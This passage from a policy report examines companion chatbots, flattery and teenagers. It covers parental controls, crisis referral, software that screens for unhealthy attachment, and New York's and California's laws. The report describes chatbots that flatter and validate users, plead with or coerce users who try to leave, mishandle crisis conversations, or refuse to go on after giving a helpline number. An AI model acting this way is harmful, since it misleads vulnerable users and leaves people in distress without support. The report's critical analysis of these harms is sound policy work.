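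Competition is unlikely to solve this, because the hint, which kept people longest, lost the company little goodwill. In the last experiment, people who read a pleading or coercive reply were much more inclined to give up the app, but those who read the hint were not.

Namvarpour and colleagues include "ease of exit" among four principles for designing companions for teenagers. It would make a good product rule because it is much easier to test for than flattery. A regulator can send an app 200 goodbyes and count the replies that do more than say goodbye.

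### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Character.AI had begun sending parents a weekly summary in March 2025, which shows the time spent and the most-used characters but not the conversations.

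These controls mostly concern time and emergencies. Switching off memory might reduce flattery a little, since OpenAI has seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but a parent would have to know about this effect. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which parents misunderstood what chatbots can do and overestimated the existing safeguards, while teenagers seldom told their parents about their chatbot use.

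Parental controls may go unused in most families. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents who use the controls are presumably more likely than average to be supervising their children already.

Supervision can also harm the teenager. A parent who receives an alert about suicidal thoughts may save a life. But a gay teenager with hostile parents may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one without controls, if an alert could reveal why they are unhappy. Limiting alerts to immediate danger and leaving out excerpts from the conversation would reduce this risk. The time summaries carry little of this risk, but parents can't use them to judge whether the chatbot's advice was good.

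### Crisis referral

Crisis referral is the measure that could do the most good in a single conversation. When a user's message suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot or a separate pop-up directs the user to a helpline. ChatGPT and Character.AI both do this.

Safeguards are often weakest at recognising a crisis and responding to it. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes one study in which commercial chatbots failed to redirect people in crisis adequately, and another in which chatbots answered some questions with information that could make a suicide attempt more lethal. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists assessed chatbots' replies to a person at risk of suicide and found that they lacked a proper risk assessment. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis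 of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, professionals noted that Replika rarely pointed users towards outside help. OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer models may do better.

Recognising a crisis isn't enough if the user feels brushed off. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes a user who felt rejected by a chatbot's safeguards and wrote, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." A user described in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) took a companion's newly distant replies as rejection and gave it up. A chatbot that gives a helpline number and then refuses to continue may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

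A 2019 trial in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* suggests that a better referral can help. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock studied people in distress on an online peer-support service. Some received a list of crisis services, while others also went through a short automated exchange about their reasons for not using one. The second group was 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. A chatbot could easily hold such an exchange, and could stay in the conversation while the user called for help.

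### Can software detect an unhealthy attachment?

A screening system reads the conversation as it happens and intervenes when the user seems to be forming an unhealthy attachment. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested one on 30 invented conversations. Ten showed an unhealthy attachment, ten were merely sycophantic and ten were neither. The language model Claude evaluated the conversation five times after each message.

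The result depended heavily on how many of the five judgments it took to block a conversation:

| Rule for blocking | Unhealthy attachment blocked | Sycophantic wrongly blocked | Other wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three agree | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Any one is enough | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude both wrote and judged the conversations and may have made the attachments unusually obvious. The test also included only 20 harmless conversations, so zero mistakes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14% on such conversations. If one conversation in 100 were unhealthy and the system wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, it would block about five harmless conversations for every unhealthy one. The system also processed roughly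 ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

The system was designed to ignore sycophancy, so it counted blocking a sycophantic conversation as an error. Someone concerned about flattery would want those conversations blocked.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether freely available models could detect 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance in their donated Replika and Character.AI conversations. The models detected 12 of them satisfactorily, at least in their best configuration. Such behaviours appeared in only about a tenth of users' messages. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on repeated patterns rather than single messages, and starting with mild interventions. This seems wiser than blocking, which could feel like the rejection that distressed users describe.

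Screening also requires software to analyse a user's most private conversations for signs of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers to protect the people who had donated chats. A company could delete its assessments quickly and keep them from advertisers, but users would have to trust that it did.

### Teaching people to use chatbots more safely

Advice on safer use is the closest equivalent to teaching someone to inject with a clean needle. In *Managing vulnerability*, Isaac, Dave and Adirim (2026) explicitly apply harm reduction to chatbots. They report on a December 2025 roundtable held by Generation Patient, an advocacy group for young adults with chronic illness. Most of the 15 participants had been young patients.

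The group assumed that young adults would use chatbots whether or not their doctors approved. It recommended lessons led by other young patients, clear guidance on safer use and a way to reach a human when the chatbot is not enough. Participants wanted the communities concerned to help decide what counts as harm. They thought some uses were fairly safe, such as helping a neurodiverse person plan a difficult conversation. They doubted that a disclaimer would stop someone in pain at night from asking a chatbot for medical advice. They wanted stricter regulation of chatbots that people use for their health.

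Peer-led teaching could plausibly help because patients may be more open with each other than with a doctor who disapproves. But the roundtable was a two-hour discussion, and none of its proposals were tested. Teaching people about AI also doesn't always change how they use it. *Warning labels* cites a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT.

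A specific technique may work better than general caution. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask don't tell* that how users phrase a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. As the title suggests, the lesson is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. The girl could write, "Is an hour enough notice to cancel a birthday dinner?" rather than "I was right to cancel." She could also ask how her sister might describe the evening.

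Rephrasing opinions as questions is good advice for people who want an honest answer. People who want reassurance, or who already think the chatbot is objective, won't follow it. A company could solve this by having the chatbot rephrase opinions as questions before it answers, so that users wouldn't have to remember to do it.

### Do these tools put the burden on the wrong people?

*Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a guide to the risks for individual users, recommends checking a chatbot's answers, thinking critically and keeping up real friendships, and says that users "remain fully responsible for the final content". That is fair when someone pastes an invented quotation into an essay, but harder to accept when a company has trained a chatbot to agree with people and the user can't tell that it is doing so.

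The company knows how often its chatbot flatters and can change this for everyone, while each parent or user has to discover the problem separately. Critics of "responsible gambling" make the same complaint about voluntary limits. *Warning labels* adds that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because they make people more sceptical of the chatbot but no less susceptible to it.

The case for these tools is that they cost little and leave people free to choose. A helpline number does not stop anyone from enjoying a companion, and an adult who knows about the flattery and still wants it can ignore a warning. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, so a well-written warning need not scare them away from useful chatbots. The tools can also be ready within weeks, while a rule against flattery may take years to write and enforce.

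A tool that is easy to add can do more harm than good if it delays a better one. In the earlier invented example, flattery causes 20,000 units of harm a month, and reforming the chatbot would prevent 9,000 of them. Suppose a warning prevents 2%, or 400 units. If companies use the warning to put off the reform by one month, the warning would take almost two years to prevent as much harm as the delay allowed.

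## What do laws on companion chatbots require?

Most laws on companion chatbots require a notice that the user is talking to a machine and a plan for responding to suicidal users. Only a few mention flattery, and the American ones protect only minors from it. New York's is the broadest, but it doesn't define flattery, and its most ambitious parts may not survive a free speech challenge.

Few of these laws bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. New York mainly regulates the product, while California also uses measures aimed at users, such as time limits and parental controls.

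### The twelve features New York bars

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits companies from offering minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. They fall into five groups:

- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions, claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or deceiving minors about its nature.
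- **Emotional engagement:** flattery or sycophancy, personal opinions or emotional appeals, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings.
- **Memory:** using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago.
- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, sexually explicit material, and putting engagement ahead of safety.
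- **Later additions:** any other feature that simulates companionship, if the state's attorney general adds it by regulation.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so on a plain reading it includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't discuss other topics. A homework helper that will also chat about a pupil's breakup has to comply.

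New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has thought about suicide and asks on Tuesday about the height of a local bridge, her Monday message would help the chatbot recognise the danger. But the rule has no exception for safety, though California's similar rule does.

Legislators made the flattery rule stricter before passing it. The version introduced in January, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), prohibited only replies that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The final law drops that condition and applies "at any point" in a conversation, so a single flattering reply could violate it. No current chatbot is likely to meet that standard. Even Claude, which Anthropic trains to avoid sycophancy, sometimes flatters people who ask for advice.

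Much will therefore depend on when the attorney general decides to sue. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot flatters 1,000 teenagers once each, the maximum penalty might be $25,000 if the product counts as one violation, or $25 million if each reply does.

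Users can't sue under the final law. The January version let them, and it presumed that a chatbot had contributed to an injury if it had encouraged users to harm themselves. Removing these provisions protects companies from many weak claims but leaves enforcement to one office.

### When does encouragement become flattery?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, thinks it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

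Flattery is sometimes easy to tell from encouragement. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether his short story is ready for a national competition. A chatbot that calls a clumsy first draft better than most published fiction and tells him not to change a word is flattering him. If it praises an opening that really is funny and tells him the ending feels rushed, it is encouraging him.

Praise for effort is harder to judge. A shy boy tells a chatbot that he finally spoke to a classmate, and it replies, "That took courage." This is probably true and kind, but an investigator who reads only the reply cannot tell whether the praise is deserved. A cautious company might remove all such remarks, which would make its chatbot colder without improving its advice.

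New York's ban on personal opinions could discourage honest advice. After the cancelled birthday dinner, a candid chatbot might tell the girl, "I think you should ring your sister." That is arguably an output framed as a personal opinion, which the law prohibits even if the user asks for it. The chatbot could give the same advice with less legal risk by saying, "An hour is short notice, and an apology might help." Companies can adapt, but the law would be better if it did not restrict candid disagreement.

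California's new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses a narrower definition: "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." This allows praise for the boy's courage and covers the overpraised story. But it could miss the reply that the girl was right to protect her energy, which endorses what she did without really praising her. New York's word "sycophancy" fits better, since the harm seems to come from the endorsement rather than the tone.

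An earlier draft in California addressed the problem more directly. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) reports that the draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. Validation was excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions. This would have covered the girl's case in principle, but a prosecutor would have had to show the validation's purpose or effect. The best evidence would be the company's own comparisons of flattering and candid versions of its chatbot, which few outsiders see.

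A better definition might combine the two states' approaches and prohibit a chatbot from endorsing conduct or beliefs without adequate grounds. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and could publish examples and a standard set of test conversations. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no such regulations as of 30 October, two days after the law was signed.

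### What happens to users of unknown age?

New York lets a company offer the barred features only to users it has checked are adults. An adult who skips the check gets the child's version, a point Brinsa (2026) makes about general assistants in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The rule therefore incidentally protects some adults from flattery, unless they prove their age.

A company may accept a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor, so ticking a box marked "I am over 18" isn't enough. The company must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

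The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business lobby about an earlier version of the bill, objects that the age checks contradict the bill's "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. This matters little in practice because a company that hasn't checked users' ages can't offer the features to anyone.

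The privacy objection is more serious. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in age-related appeals. New York's deletion rule reduces this risk, but users can't easily confirm that a company has followed it.

Age estimates are also sometimes wrong. If software mistook 5% of adults for minors, a chatbot with five million adult users in the state would put 250,000 of them on the child's version until they proved their age another way. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet could tolerate this, but it would be worse for a lonely adult whose companion suddenly lost everything it had stored about them.

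### California's risk assessments and audits

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. For users of all ages, it requires companies to give notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and to publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. For users a company knows are minors, the law added measures against sexual content and a reminder every three hours to take a break. It had no rule on flattery.

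The same year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. This test is hard to meet because almost any chatbot can produce a dangerous reply if someone tries hard enough, so the bill could have effectively banned companion chatbots for children.

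Newsom signed a compromise, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027:

1. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company assesses its risks to children and documents how it has reduced them.
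2. It takes "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children, including excessive flattery, simulated romance and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.
3. It switches off long-term memory and push notifications by default, and limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
4. An independent auditor checks whether it has complied.

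"Reasonable measures" is a more realistic standard than New York's, since a company can meet it without preventing every flattering reply. But the company can also more easily argue that a weak effort was reasonable. The audit is meant to prevent this, although an auditor can confirm that a company has a policy on flattery without finding out how often its chatbot flatters users.

The public may never see the audit results. Successive summaries by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, who would publish an annual overview. Under the final law, the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents won't be able to use the audits to compare chatbots.

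Unlike in New York, injured children and their parents can sue, but only for actual harm, which is hard to prove when the complaint is flattery. A family might be able to show that a chatbot contributed to an overdose, but could hardly show that it ended a teenager's friendship.

Companies in California can determine users' ages, starting with information from the phone's operating system or app store, which spares users from showing identification to every chatbot company. Alternatively, they can give everyone most of the children's protections. This could give adults a less flattering chatbot without any age check, though a company that sells romantic chatbots is unlikely to choose this option.

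SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, and the deletion has no delayed start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old three-hour reminders seem likely to lapse six months before SB 1119's new protections begin.

### Other states and Congress

By July 2026, 12 states had some kind of law on consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These laws usually require disclosing that the chatbot is an AI and responding to signs of suicidal intent. New York has required both since November 2025, for users of any age. Its notice rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1702* (2026), requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Violations can cost $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

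Such notices do little to reduce flattery, and the crisis protocols aren't meant to. A chatbot can obey both rules and still tell every user who describes a quarrel that the other person is to blame.

Washington State's 2026 law, which also takes effect in January 2027, goes further by prohibiting manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged. These include excessive praise intended to create emotional attachment or prolong use, and simulated distress when a user wants to leave. The ban on simulated distress is much easier to test, because the ban on praise requires an inspector to show what the praise was designed to do.

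In Congress, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, make companies verify every user's age, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced a month earlier, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent and require companies to alert the parent to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither bill has become law, and neither has a general rule against flattery.

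Prosecutors can also use older laws against deceptive business practices, which protect adults too. The California committee's analysis cites a letter in which 42 attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's choices. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win, adults could gain protection from some forms of flattery without a new law, but a court case takes years and decides only the dispute in that case.

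### China, Europe, Britain and Australia

China has the broadest rules. The government published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and issued the final version in April 2026, which took effect in July. One access rule bars companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Companies also may not pander to users of any age so much that it encourages dependence and damages their real relationships. They must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily.

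China's rule against pandering to users is the clearest protection for adults against flattery in any of these laws, and it addresses a harm that researchers have measured. But "pandering" is as vague as "flattery", and China's rules also restrict political content. A government that can punish a company because its chatbot agrees with users too readily could use that power against opinions it dislikes. A democratic country that copied the rule would need a narrower definition and independent courts.

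Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The Act doesn't mention flattery, but a chatbot that used manipulation or deception to persuade a manic patient to stop taking his medicine might break these rules. One that talked a girl out of an apology almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with younger users allowed if their parents consent.

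Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. It can fail to cover a companion chatbot that talks to one person, doesn't search the web and produces no pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. This change would help against serious abuse, but it wouldn't restrict flattery, which is legal.

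Since March 2026, Australia has required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, using age checks where necessary. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The rules don't cover flattery. They are separate from the country's minimum age for social media accounts.

| Rules | Access rule | Product rule on flattery | User-side measures | Are adults protected from flattery? |
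|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | None; age check for barred features | Bars flattery and sycophancy | AI notices under the 2025 law | Only if their age is unchecked |
| California, from July 2027 | None by default; parents can block under-16s | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Time limits, notices, parental controls | Only if a company treats everyone as a child |
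| Washington, from January 2027 | None | Bars excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use | AI notices | No |
| GUARD Act (bill) | No companions under 18 | None | AI notices | No |
| CHAT Act (bill) | Parental consent under 18 | None | AI notices, alerts to parents | No |
| China | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Bars excessive pandering | Time reminders | Yes |
| European Union | None | None, but bans harmful manipulation | AI notices | Only in extreme cases |
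| Britain | None for companions as such | None | None specific to companions | No |
| Australia | Age checks for harmful content | None | Varies by service | No |

### Should minors have companions at all?

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Its best argument is that a company can't list in advance everything a simulated friend might do to a lonely child. Pluribus News quotes Amina Fazlullah, the group's head of technology policy, as saying that the group's research found companions giving dangerous advice and manipulating users emotionally. A minimum age is also easier for parents to understand than a list of twelve features.

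It is hard to decide which chatbots to ban. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A ban on companion apps alone would leave many of them unaffected, and a wider ban would also take away chatbots they use for homework.

Common Sense Media supported New York's bill, which leaves chatbots available to minors, and worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure that the two later dropped. This suggests that it considers product rules worthwhile even where a ban isn't achievable.

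Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, compares a ban to a product recall. When a cot is found to be dangerous, regulators take it off the market until the manufacturer fixes it, which people don't generally consider prohibition. On this view, companies should have to show that companion chatbots are safe for children, rather than parents having to prove harm after a child dies. The argument is strong because companies could run the necessary trials and mostly haven't. A recall would give them a reason to pay for those trials.

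But unlike a cot, a chatbot changes after its safety test, so companies would need to repeat at least part of the test after each major update. Children may also grieve for a recalled chatbot. A recall therefore makes most sense for products that few children use yet, such as talking toys. Before recalling an established product, a regulator should state what evidence would end the recall, because otherwise a temporary measure could easily become permanent.

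The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, argued against a Minnesota bill that would have barred minors from recreational chatbots. In *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025), ITIF argues that such bans take away benefits, create problems with age checks and fail to stop children who use VPNs or their parents' details.

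The first objection has some force because many teenagers use characters for comfort or for writing stories. The evidence on evasion is more complicated. In the first months of Australia's social media age limit, weak enforcement was a bigger problem than children finding ways around the checks, and companies can improve enforcement. Some teenagers will still borrow an adult's account, and they may then get the version of the chatbot with the fewest safeguards.

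ITIF's argument is also stronger against bans than against product rules. A teenager in New York can still use a chatbot for algebra or describe a quarrel to it.

### Should the law prohibit features or require companies to manage risks?

Supporters of New York's approach want fixed limits on design. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says the sponsors wrote the bill with the attorney general, Letitia James. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, calls the bill the country's strongest protection for young AI users and says the industry "killed or gutted" bills elsewhere that year.

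Under a risk assessment, a company that profits from users' attachment decides how dangerous that attachment is and what response is reasonable. A fixed prohibition applies whatever the company concludes, and it binds every competitor too.

Prohibition works well for features that an inspector can recognise, such as a chatbot claiming to be human. Flattery is a matter of degree and depends on facts outside the conversation, so banning it gives less certainty than supporters hope for. California's approach suits flattery better in principle, because a company can measure how often its chatbot flatters users and lower that rate. However, the law sets no target and keeps the audits secret.

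The Business Council predicts that New York's rules will amount to a ban on minors, which is plausible given companies' incentives. If a company earned $100 a year from a teenage user, one maximum penalty would equal 250 years of that revenue. Excluding teenagers may be cheaper than training a separate chatbot for them, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors before any of these laws required it. Companies that make general assistants have more reason to keep teenagers, who may become paying customers as adults. New York's rules could therefore lead companion apps to exclude minors and OpenAI to change ChatGPT for them, although the law treats both products alike.

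### Could a court strike down a rule against flattery?

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to regulate speech, including much of what children may read or hear. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. Chatbot companies could make the same argument about flattery, since no long-term experiment has tested its effects on teenagers.

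New York's rule is especially vulnerable to legal challenge because it depends on what the chatbot tells the user. Under it, a chatbot may tell a boy that his poem is bad but not that it is a masterpiece. Judges are usually suspicious of laws that allow criticism of something but forbid praise of it.

The state has two good replies. It could argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech at all, because no person decides to say it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected. The parties settled in January 2026, before the case produced a final answer. The state could also argue that it is regulating a defective product that presents flattery as honest opinion. This argument fits the experiments, in which people described sycophantic replies as objective, but it fits less well when a teenager knowingly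 asks a fictional character for compliments.

The legal case for requiring age checks is stronger than it was. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, even though they burden adults. The Court relied on states' power to keep pornography from minors, so its reasoning doesn't obviously extend to a chatbot that gives its users ordinary compliments.

The rules on sexual material are therefore the most likely to survive a court challenge, and simple AI notices would probably survive too. The bans on flattery and personal opinions are the most vulnerable. If a court strikes down one part of New York's law, a clause keeps the rest in force, so the state could lose its ban on flattery while the other eleven features remain illegal.
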